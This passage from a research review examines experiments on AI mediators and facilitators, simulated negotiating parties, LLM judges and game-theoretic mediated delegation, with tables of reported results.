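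A dispute that ended in a walkout counted as zero points, so the higher scores with the AI could come from more agreements, better agreements or both. Hale and Gratch don't report points for completed deals alone. The analysis also compares the AI only with the human mediators, who were novices and may have done no good or even some harm, since their disputes had the highest rate of impasse. The experiment therefore suggests that an AI mediator does better than an untrained person when there is something to trade, but it doesn't show that parties score more with an AI mediator than with none.

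The sellers learned only afterward which other participants had been AI. People who know from the start that the mediator is a machine might trust it less or find it easier to ignore. A real seller would also have another reason to walk away, because refusing a refund means keeping the money.

### Tone, information or trades

The AI mediator may have done better than the novices because it calmed the sellers, had information about what each side wanted, or proposed trades.

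The human mediators also had access to the priorities, so access alone can't explain the difference, but they seem to have used the priorities less. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of the points where a mediator could have spoken, compared with 7% for the humans, a highly significant difference. The AI spoke only slightly more often, so most of the gap comes from what it said.

The suggestions also differed in quality. One human mediator told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises", which left them to work out the terms. The AI offered packages they could accept or amend, such as returning the jersey for a full refund while both sides updated their reviews. Some of the AI's ideas, such as store credit, were outside the four issues and couldn't add points directly, though they may have made a refund easier to accept.

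Proposing trades is the most plausible explanation for the difference in points, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of tone, because AI messages typically did several things at once. The average AI message fitted 3.12 categories of mediator behavior, such as active listening, asking for clarification and suggesting a trade, while the average human message fitted 1.07. Hale and Gratch also don't show that the sellers who calmed down were the ones who got better deals. A cleaner experiment would show the AI the parties' priorities in only half of the disputes, and within each half let it propose trades only some of the time.

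An experiment with couples comes closer to separating tone from content. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a chat program that coaches each partner privately instead of mediating in front of both. When someone is about to send an insult, accusation or command, the program holds the message back, though the user can always send it unchanged. The simplest version only warns that it has detected verbal aggression. A neutral version explains how to express the feelings and needs behind the message and suggests new wording. An empathetic version does the same in a warm tone and rewards revisions with points and thumbs-up symbols.

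Chan and colleagues had 31 people discuss real disagreements with their partners for up to 16 minutes, once with each version and once with no help. The table shows their median self-ratings on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks ratings that were significantly better than with no help.

| Version | Better communication, less aggression | More self-reflection and empathy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.00 | 5.17 |
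| Warning only | 5.29 | 5.50 |
| Neutral rewording | 5.71* | 5.83 |
| Empathetic rewording | 5.71* | 6.00* |

A warning alone made no significant difference, so the pause it forced wasn't enough. People did better when the program showed them what they could say instead. Warmth may also have helped. Most participants (70%) thought the empathetic version was the most effective, but its ratings were not significantly higher than the neutral version's, and the points and symbols could account for part of its appeal.

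Some participants changed their minds when they used the program in everyday conflicts over the next four weeks. They said they were too angry to read the longer, empathetic suggestions and found the shorter, neutral ones easier to take in. Only 14 people completed this phase, but their comments are a reason to doubt whether a mediator should try to do three things in every message. Chan and colleagues didn't measure whether the couples resolved their disagreements.

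### How hard to push

Mediators disagree about whether they should propose solutions. Some suggest terms, which Hale and Gratch call evaluative mediation, while others only help the parties communicate. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator leaned toward suggesting terms, although its prompt asked it to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

Research on human mediators gives some grounds for caution. The *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (Wissler, 2018) summarizes an American Bar Association review of 47 studies, 39 of them on mediation. No type of mediator behavior had the same effect in every study (Indisputably, *Lessons From the ABA's Excellent Report on Mediator Techniques*). Pressure sometimes produced more settlements. But in nearly all the studies, pressing or criticizing the parties either worsened their relationship and their view of the process or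 had no effect on them (Indisputably, *What Do We Know About Best Practices in Mediation?*). Asking the parties for their own ideas and paying attention to their emotions looked more promising.

A study of small-claims cases, *What works in alternative dispute resolution?* (2019), supports the same conclusion. Asking participants for solutions was associated with the widest range of benefits, while solutions offered by the mediator were associated with worse long-term results. More time in separate private meetings was also associated with worse outcomes, which raises doubts about the private questioning that AI mediators could do cheaply. These associations may not be causal, because a mediator may meet the parties separately or start proposing terms when the talks are already going badly.

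The Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* distinguishes reflecting what the parties say, eliciting their ideas, and offering or telling them solutions, but notes that mediators often use more than one of these methods. The AI in Hale and Gratch's experiment often combined reflecting and offering in the same message, restating what each side wanted before proposing a package.

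The experiment couldn't have detected long-term harm from this because the parties, unlike real tenants and landlords or colleagues, had no relationship outside the role-play. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator called Spritz. They valued it as a neutral presence that organized the discussion and softened disagreement. But the more active a role they imagined for such a mediator in guiding or challenging a team, the more they questioned its neutrality.

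A sensible compromise is for the mediator to ask questions before proposing a deal. In the espresso negotiation, it could first ask both sides whether anything besides price matters to them. If delivery comes up, the parties may find the trade themselves and be more willing to keep to it. If it doesn't, the mediator can suggest a package and ask each side what it would change.

There is still little evidence from real disputes. Dyspute.ai, which offers an AI mediator for everyday conflicts such as withheld security deposits, relaunched its product in January 2026, according to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, and its pilots are just starting to produce case data. Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) registered a study with human participants, *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, that runs until March 2027. Some participants will bargain through a mediating algorithm and others will exchange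 offers directly, a comparison missing from Hale and Gratch's analysis of points.

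## Mediating between simulated parties

Hale and Gratch's experiment with people was too small to show whether an AI mediator prevents impasses. If language models play the parties, a researcher can run thousands of disputes, repeat each one with a different mediator, and make the parties as stubborn as necessary. But the results describe how models behave, so their value depends on how closely those models resemble the people or AI agents the mediator will serve.

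Erdogan and colleagues' AI also mediated between models in the trading game, but the researchers could calculate exactly what each party gained in that game. Disputes with open-ended conversation are harder to score.

### Group negotiations among models

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts six training exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. Each has three to six parties and three to five issues, with several options per issue. In one exercise, a health plan and a drug company negotiate over a new antidepressant. They must agree on the discount, a sales threshold, marketing support, whether the plan will also list competing drugs, and whether the contract lasts two years or five. Each party starts with its own ranking of the options.

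Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, played every party. Before each turn, all the parties privately drafted thoughts, a model scored each party's motivation to speak, and the party with the highest score spoke. The mediator watched the conversation and could take any turn.

Liu and colleagues compared two mediators. The generic one used a simple prompt to decide when to speak and another to decide what to say. The "socially intelligent" one first looked for four kinds of trouble: conflicting views of the issues, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. If the trouble seemed urgent enough, it drafted three strategies, scored them and used the best.

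To measure progress, GPT-4.1 read each message and recorded the speaker's position on every issue the message mentioned. For other issues, it kept the speaker's last known position. It then scored every pair of parties from 0 to 1 on five criteria: shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, agreement on terms, a cooperative tone, and a similar way of making decisions. The group's agreement score is the average across pairs, issues and criteria. The main result is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

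Only one of the five criteria is agreement on terms. Suppose a mediator persuades the café and the restaurant to be polite, raising their tone score from 0.2 to 0.7, but they remain just as far apart on price. Their agreement score still rises by 0.1.

The table shows the average rise in percentage points. Each figure covers 30 conversations.

| Parties' instructions | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
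|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate the others | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Compete | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped competing parties, who made little progress alone. For avoiding parties, results were worse with either mediator than with none. These parties settled the easy issues first, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a mediator who speaks often can disrupt an agreement that is forming on its own. But the averages have no margins of error, and with only five runs per exercise, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

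The socially intelligent mediator also reacted faster when agreement dropped, but faster may not be better. On one exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 was the fastest of three models tested as mediator and raised agreement the least, by 4.7 points. GPT-4.1 raised it by 9.0 points and o4-mini, a slower OpenAI reasoning model, by 9.3.

### Simulated legal disputes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a system called AgentMediation from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. In one dispute, Sun agreed in 2009 to transfer his rights to a public apartment to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square meter. Gong paid and took over the apartment, but the paperwork stalled, and in 2023 the local government halted all such transfers. The two then had to agree on a refund. The real mediators proposed 20,000 yuan per square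 meter, based on the prices of similar homes, and both sides accepted.

The court's records leave out what the parties said to each other, so models act it out in five stages:

1. The system presents the dispute.
2. The parties and the mediator introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the established facts and drafts a proposal, listing the points in dispute and the relevant laws.
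4. Everyone discusses the proposal.
5. The mediator writes a final solution, which each party accepts, rejects or leaves undecided.

By default there is one mediator, which can't look up laws, and the discussion lasts up to five rounds. The parties have no assigned style. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 played every role. A mediation counts as a success only if all parties accept, which happened in 82% of disputes under the default settings.

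Chen and colleagues varied one thing at a time and produced more than 14,000 simulated mediations. The parties' style made the largest difference.

| Assigned style | Success if one party has it | Success if all parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

These results partly follow from the instructions, because a party told to put its own interests first will reject more proposals. The rates also depend on the parties being unable to change style during the talks. In a subset of 100 disputes where they could, success among avoiding parties rose from 36% to 85%. Competing parties played by DeepSeek-V3 barely improved, from 8% to 9%, but those played by another Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, improved from 18% to 44%.

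The success rate also varied with the cause of the dispute. Chen and colleagues rewrote each case to add or intensify one cause of conflict. The success rate was 68% when the cause was an outside event such as a natural disaster, 61% for a legal problem, 53% for conflicting information, 47% for competition over resources and 36% for misconduct such as deception. All five rates are below the default of 82%, as one would expect when a dispute gains another problem, so the differences between causes are more informative than the overall drop.

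The effect of style also depended on the cause of the conflict. In the subset of 100, parties competing over resources reached agreement 90% of the time if their style was collaborative and 1% if it was competitive.

Changes to the procedure had smaller effects. In the same subset, success fell from 92% to 87% without the opening statements, to 84% without the draft proposal and to 61% without the closing stage. More rounds of discussion helped only slightly. Giving the mediator a legal search tool raised the share of relevant laws it cited from 30% to 36%, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether better citations led to more settlements.

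The study also had no runs without a mediator, so it is unclear how much the mediator contributed to the 82%. The parties might have settled most of these cases by themselves.

Chen and colleagues note that their results match theories from social psychology, such as the idea that misconduct provokes anger, which makes compromise harder. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because a language model's training data probably covered these theories, so it can reproduce the behavior they describe.

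### How simulated groups differ from human ones

Chen and colleagues checked realism more directly by asking legal experts to compare simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions that other experts had reconstructed. The evaluators saw little difference on most criteria. But neither version was a record of a real mediation, and a simulated mediation can sound realistic but end differently than a real one would.

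Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared how human discussions and AI agents' replays of them ended. Shao used 100 recorded human discussions of a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Each group saw four cards and had to decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers. For each human participant, Shao created an agent that began with that person's initial answer. The agents then discussed the puzzle without a mediator.

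All members ended with the same answer in 24% of the human groups. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 86% of groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Part of this gap comes from how the human data were recorded, because about a fifth of the people never posted a message and the dataset kept their last known answer. Among the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% agreed, compared with 85.2% and 95.6% of the matching model groups, which leaves gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao found almost the same gaps when comparing the answers people actually submitted, which covered 98 groups.

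When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents could not recognize the famous puzzle, the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time. In 74.0% of all groups, the agents agreed on a wrong answer, so the models were not simply better at finding the right one.

A small second test suggests that researchers can't correct for this by subtracting 40 points from every simulated agreement rate. Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a subject with no right answer, and the agents held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the 20 students had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to expect the error to vary with the subject, and most disputes resemble the ethics discussion more than the puzzle.

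Model groups also start with less disagreement than human groups. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reports on groups of five agents that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents filled in the same surveys as the human participants, before and after discussion. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between members' answers. Before discussion, it was 18.8 for people and 6.5 for models. Afterward, it fell to 17.6 for people and rose slightly to 6.8 for models. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, roughly half the human level.

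In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents different personalities, using personas based on clusters of real survey responses. This raised the starting diversity to 27.7, but the agents still didn't change their minds the way people do. On the pilot's topics, people had moved closer together on which policies they preferred, and somewhat less on the considerations behind those preferences. The agents moved closer on the considerations but not on the policies. A mediator that helps people turn shared reasons into a shared choice might therefore appear ineffective when tested on such agents.

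Flechtner also measured how well a group's reasons fit its choices, using the Deliberative Reason Index:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs of members)

For each pair, c is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and p is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. If two members largely share reasons (c = 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (p = 0.2), their index is 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.2. If c and p are both 0.2, the index is 1. Members who disagree can therefore score well, as long as their disagreement about policy reflects a disagreement about reasons.

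Discussion raised the index by 0.099 for people and by about 0.029 for models with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Yet the models' discussions scored almost as high as human ones on an automated rating of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 versus 2.98 out of 4). The agents were courteous and gave reasons, but they rarely defended incompatible positions, so a mediator had few conflicts to resolve.

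### Parties that agree too easily

When parties agree easily, a good mediator's effect can be hard to detect because there is little room for improvement. Suppose a mediator multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If people would otherwise agree half the time, their odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1 and the agreement rate rises from 50% to 60%. If simulated parties would otherwise agree 96% of the time, their odds rise from 24:1 to 36:1, but the agreement rate rises only to 97.3%. Reliably detecting the first increase takes roughly 400 negotiations with the mediator and 400 without, while detecting the second takes about 3,000 of each.

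Agreeable parties can also make a bad mediator look good, because they accept whatever it proposes. When every party in AgentMediation was accommodating, 97% of the mediations succeeded, but the parties rated their satisfaction at only 53 out of 100. Collaborating parties succeeded about as often and rated their satisfaction at 61. Chen and colleagues call the first result surface-level consensus, in which the parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied.

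A researcher could test whether simulated parties agree too readily by having the mediator propose lopsided deals. If the success rate hardly falls, it measures the parties' agreeableness more than the mediator's skill.

Instructing the parties to compete makes agreement harder, but it also means the researcher decides how stubborn they are. Shao found that telling chat-mode agents to stay faithful to an assigned role lowered their agreement rate from 98.7% to 81.7%. Regularly reminding them of their original answers didn't lower it further. Small choices in the prompt can therefore change the agreement rate by more than any mediator did in ProMediate.

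### AI agents that represent real people

Testing a mediator on models is less of a compromise when the parties to the actual dispute are AI agents. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. At the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents contributed 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and saves what it learns as a written memory. It then checks on a schedule for new deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient to represent the user. The user can also send it into a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them again about the topic. The agent writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own.

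The website chooses the winner by the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine, but no central mediator writes the statements, and the group does not have to meet. When someone adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to reconsider. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the website then recalculates the result.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they relied on memory alone than when they had interviewed their users about the topic. On a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 when written from memory and 0.649 when written after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview,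 and the users interviewed may have had unusual views, but the pattern fits Flechtner's finding that models start out too much alike.

This creates a new kind of error for a mediator, which may find common ground among the agents that doesn't exist among their users. The website relies on users to correct their agents and sends them a weekly email about an action worth reviewing, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system had ever revised one. A mediator could reduce the problem by telling agents to interview their users about the topic before it looks for a compromise, although each interview uses some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

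### Models as judges

In most of these experiments, a model also judges how well the mediator did. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how skillfully mediators handled problems in the conversation. Its average ratings were 4.84 out of 5 for the mediator running on GPT-4.1, 3.87 for o4-mini and 3.79 for Claude Sonnet 4, although o4-mini had raised agreement more than GPT-4.1 had. GPT-4.1 may have deserved its higher rating, but a judge can also favor messages that resemble its own.

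The ratings of individual messages had almost no correlation (0.01) with how the trend in agreement changed afterward. Liu and colleagues suggest that competing parties may reject even good suggestions, and that a skilled mediator may expose a hidden disagreement, which lowers agreement at first but helps later. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that the judge gives high ratings to messages that sound like good mediation.

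How often people agree with a model's judgments depends on the question. In a study by Liu and colleagues, people who compared two excerpts agreed with the model about which showed more consensus in 91% of cases. People also confirmed 83.5% of the positions that the model had extracted from messages. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's ratings with those of legal experts on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 on the risk that a dispute would go to court but only 0.36 on the parties' satisfaction. The experts' agreement with one another on satisfaction was just 0.34, so there was no reliable human standard to compare the model with.

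Using a second judge can expose problems that would go unnoticed with only one. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the opinions on their website. Three of them used a single model call and differed only in the prompt. The judges compared the statement from the ordinary prompt with the one from a prompt asking for specifics. GPT-5.4 mini chose the specific statement as the better representation of an agent's views in 26% of clear verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 87%. With only one judge, the researchers would have drawn a confident conclusion about the prompt that depended on which judge they used.

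The two judges did agree that the website's own method was the most representative and that the specific prompt's statements were the easiest to act on. Their agreement makes these results more trustworthy, though two models can still share a bias.

### A facilitator that learned from human sessions

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a mediator learns from its verdicts. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed a facilitator, which helps groups converse whether or not they need to reach agreement. The participants were real people, unlike the simulated parties in ProMediate, which Ziyi Liu also led.

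The researchers first recruited 432 people in groups of three. Each group discussed a political question, negotiated over money and chose a charity to receive a donation. In the negotiation, the amount available depended on who joined the deal: $9 for A and B, $7 for A and C, $5 for B and C, or $10 for all three. Gemini 3 Flash acted as facilitator, using a separate expert-written prompt for each task.

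The new facilitator learned from these recorded sessions, not from its own. It used the same model, but a written playbook replaced the expert prompts. The playbook started empty and went through 30 rounds of revision:

1. A model read transcripts along with the participants' ratings and the outcomes, and drew lessons from them.
2. A second model turned the lessons into changes to individual rules.
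3. At selected moments in other recorded conversations, the facilitator decided whether to speak and what to say, once with the old playbook and once with the new one.
4. A judge model picked the better decision without knowing which playbook had produced it.
5. Another model looked for patterns in the new playbook's losses and passed them on to the next round.

The system also tracked which rules had helped or hurt, and deleted those that did more harm than good or that the facilitator never used. The final playbook had 53 rules for the facilitator, such as staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, asking one person one question at a time, and explaining what is still possible when a participant leaves.

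An early version of the judge barely agreed with human raters (0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1). Learning from this judge produced a rule that the facilitator must speak at fixed intervals, which no human rater had endorsed. Liu and colleagues then had the judge identify the state of the conversation, such as productive, confused or stalled, before it compared the two decisions. Agreement with the majority of human raters rose to 0.70.

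The improved judge compared decisions by the learned facilitator and the expert prompts at 736 moments in conversations that the system had not learned from. It preferred the learned facilitator's decisions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers then tried the playbook with 462 new people, who did the same three tasks.

| Outcome | Expert prompts | Learned playbook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
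| Friction and anger, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfort speaking up, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Groups that agreed who would share the money | 90.3% | 89.6% | 0.85 |
| Share of those deals with a valid split | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 203 | 144 | < 0.001 |

A single playbook thus did about as well as three specialized prompts, with less friction and fewer words. The judge preferred it, but it didn't produce better task outcomes. Deals whose shares added up to less than the available money rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138, perhaps because a quieter facilitator missed more arithmetic mistakes. Liu and colleagues treat this increase as suggestive because it is one of several outcomes they tested. People also thought the learned facilitator made their discussions less productive,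 even after an adjustment for their lower initial expectations of AI.

The judge could easily have missed this because it considered one moment at a time. Silence at any one moment is rarely a mistake, but it can be if it lasts throughout a confused conversation. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the two groups took part at different times instead of being randomly assigned. Because every group had a facilitator, the experiment can't show whether either version was better than having no facilitator.

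### Comparing two designs on the same parties

Simulated parties could still help a developer choose between two mediators, even if they agree far too often. Suppose people would reach agreement 50% of the time with one design and 60% with another, while simulated parties would do so 80% and 88% of the time. Both simulated rates are too high, but they still rank the designs correctly. The developer can also replay a simulated dispute from the same message with each mediator, which is impossible with people because they remember the first attempt.

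This argument assumes that the parties' unrealistic behavior doesn't favor one design over the other, which the ProMediate results give reason to doubt. The socially intelligent mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points among competing parties but lost by 1.1 among avoiding parties. If these differences are real, a developer choosing between the two would need evidence from outside the simulation about which simulated parties are most like the real ones.

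Even when a change helps in every simulation, the size of the benefit may not carry over from one simulation to another. Shao compared agents that could read one another's messages with agents that worked on the puzzle separately. With the same model, seeing the messages raised agreement by 56 percentage points in chat mode but only 9 in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents already agreed 91% of the time without messages, so agreement had little room to rise. A developer who tested only the reasoning agents might conclude that communication hardly matters.

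The argument also assumes that the judge is not biased toward either design. If the judge favors one mediator's writing style, repeating the comparison thousands of times only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Games with fixed payoffs, including those in which the mediator acts for the parties, avoid this problem because the researcher can count what each party gained.

Some comparisons do hold across models. When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GLM-4-Plus, success under the default settings fell from 82% to 71%, but groups of competing parties still did worst and groups of compromising or collaborating parties still did best. This result compares types of parties, and a developer would want the same consistency when comparing mediators. Because a mediator design that does best in a single setup may only suit those parties, it is worth trying with people once it has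 done best with several party models, several party styles and more than one judge.

Mediators that will serve AI agents are best tested on agents with instructions written by their users. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition had such instructions and often failed to reach a deal, so a mediator would have many opportunities to help.

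## Mediators that act for the parties

Even after the café and the restaurant agree on $925, each may fear being cheated if it goes first. An acting mediator can solve this commitment problem by paying and shipping on behalf of the parties that delegate to it.

### Why delegating is never worse

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of acting mediators and published it in full in 2009. The theory is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and each get 1 instead of 2.

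Tennenholtz explains in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that a mediator gives the players a third option, which is to delegate their move to it. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Either player can still play directly. The table shows what one player gets in each case.

| Player's own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
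|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player, who gets the same payoff as by defecting directly: 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, because the mediator defects against anyone who acts directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting directly, and it is better when the other player also delegates.

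Both players delegating is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. They also can't both gain by changing their choices together, since no outcome gives both more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an equilibrium with this extra stability a strong mediated equilibrium.

The $100 game with a first-strike advantage has the same structure, since an equal split gives each player $50 but a surprise attack is worth $55. A mediator could split the money equally if both players delegated, and attack on behalf of the one who delegated if the other did not. If both sides then attacked at once, the player who stayed out could expect only $30, so both would do better to delegate. But for two states, delegating would mean giving the mediator control of their armies, which is far harder than giving it a payment for an espresso machine.

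### What the result depends on

The players must know the mediator's plan in advance, because a player who suspects that the mediator would cooperate for a lone delegator has reason not to delegate. Under that plan, delegating would earn 0 against a defector, and a player who expected the other to delegate could earn 3 by defecting.

Delegation must also be binding. If the café could cancel after the mediator had shipped the machine on the restaurant's behalf, the café would keep both the machine and the money. An escrow service prevents this by taking the payment before anything ships.

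Finally, the mediator has to know the payoffs well enough to tell which actions leave both sides better off, and the parties have to see that its plan benefits them. In a real negotiation, some information about payoffs is private, and a party may misreport it.

When these conditions hold, the idea extends well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove that a mediator can make any outcome an equilibrium if every player prefers it to some existing equilibrium. The mediator carries out the better outcome if everyone delegates. If anyone doesn't, it plays the old equilibrium strategies for those who delegated. If only one player stays out, that player therefore can't do better than in the old equilibrium.

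Stopping groups from leaving together is harder. Tennenholtz reports a result for symmetric games, in which all n players have the same options and payoffs. If n is divisible by k × (k − 1) × … × 1, a mediator can achieve the highest total gains while ensuring that no group of up to k players can profit by leaving. His example is Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, so the guarantee covers groups of up to five (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). Buyers and sellers rarely have symmetric positions, so the result doesn't cover most negotiations.

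### Whether language models delegate

A rational player would delegate in the prisoner's dilemma, but a language model might not see why. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each of these six models to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are those above.
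- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep or contribute one point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so a contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Undercutting a matching price by $1 pays until both are down to $2.
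- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does.

As in the simulated marketplace with an acting mediator, the players designed the mediator themselves. Each player proposed a design by filling in a table with the action the mediator would take if one player delegated, if two did, and so on. The players then voted for every design they approved of, and the design with the most votes was used, with ties broken at random. After the vote, each player decided whether to delegate.

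For comparison, players in other runs could propose and vote on a contract, which set payments between players for each action and took effect only if everyone signed. In the repeated version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

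The table converts average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
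| Average after selection for higher payoffs | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without help, the newer models defected almost every time. Mediation raised the average tenfold. Another mechanism gave players a new partner each round and showed them that partner's record. It reached only 0.32, which fell to 0.23 when players also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

Contracts did better than mediation overall, but nearly all of their lead comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates fails if a single player stays out. If each player delegates 80% of the time, everyone delegates 64% of the time with two players but only 51% with three. Contracts also need everyone to sign, but the models signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator.

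(In the trust game, the total payoff is the same whether the second player shares the returns or keeps everything. A high score there shows that the first player invested, not that both gained.)

#### Why some models stayed out

Under mediation, the two Gemini versions, Claude and GPT-5.2 scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The Qwen model scored 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24, because neither delegated consistently. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern, but not when one option is never worse than the others.

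Weaker models also designed worse mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's designs tended to fail in both of these games, Qwen's in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. Voting reduced the effect of bad designs, because the players needed only one good design and could usually recognize it.

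Even a well-designed mediator can leave a seller with a reason not to delegate. In the traveler's dilemma, a mediator can name $5 for each seller if both delegate and $2 if only one does. Both delegating is then an equilibrium, because a seller who leaves gets at most $2 instead of $5. But if the other seller has named $5 directly, a lone delegator earns $4 and would have earned $6 by naming $4 directly. No mediator that sets prices based only on the number of delegators can avoid this, because the best reply depends on the other seller's price.

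A mediator able to see that price could undercut it by $1. What a mediator can achieve therefore depends on what it can observe. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study this in *Routing Mediators* and identify a class of mediators that can produce fair and efficient outcomes from which no group gains by defecting.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in all four games. A player who delegates alone gains nothing, so nobody has a reason to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can easily leave this equilibrium, because delegating alone makes a player no worse off, and delegating makes them better off on average if there is any chance that the other player delegates too. This would be harder for parties that must pay a fee or reveal something to the mediator.

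#### What happens when users switch models

People who use AI agents may replace those that perform badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each step, a model's share grows or shrinks according to how well it scores against the current mix:

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)

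A model that earns one point more than another gains about 10.5% relative to the other per step. After 1,000 steps, mediation reached a score of 1.00.

Models that delegated unreliably lost their share of the population, but no model changed its behavior, so GPT-4o did not learn to delegate. With no mechanism, the same pressure lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02 because it eliminated models that still cooperated sometimes. Competition between agents thus reduces cooperation when there is no mechanism, but it favors the use of a well-designed mediator. A real market would probably keep some poor delegators, since people also choose models for their price and for other tasks. Nobody has yet run this test with agents built to exploit the mediator.

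### Helping delegators without punishing the rest

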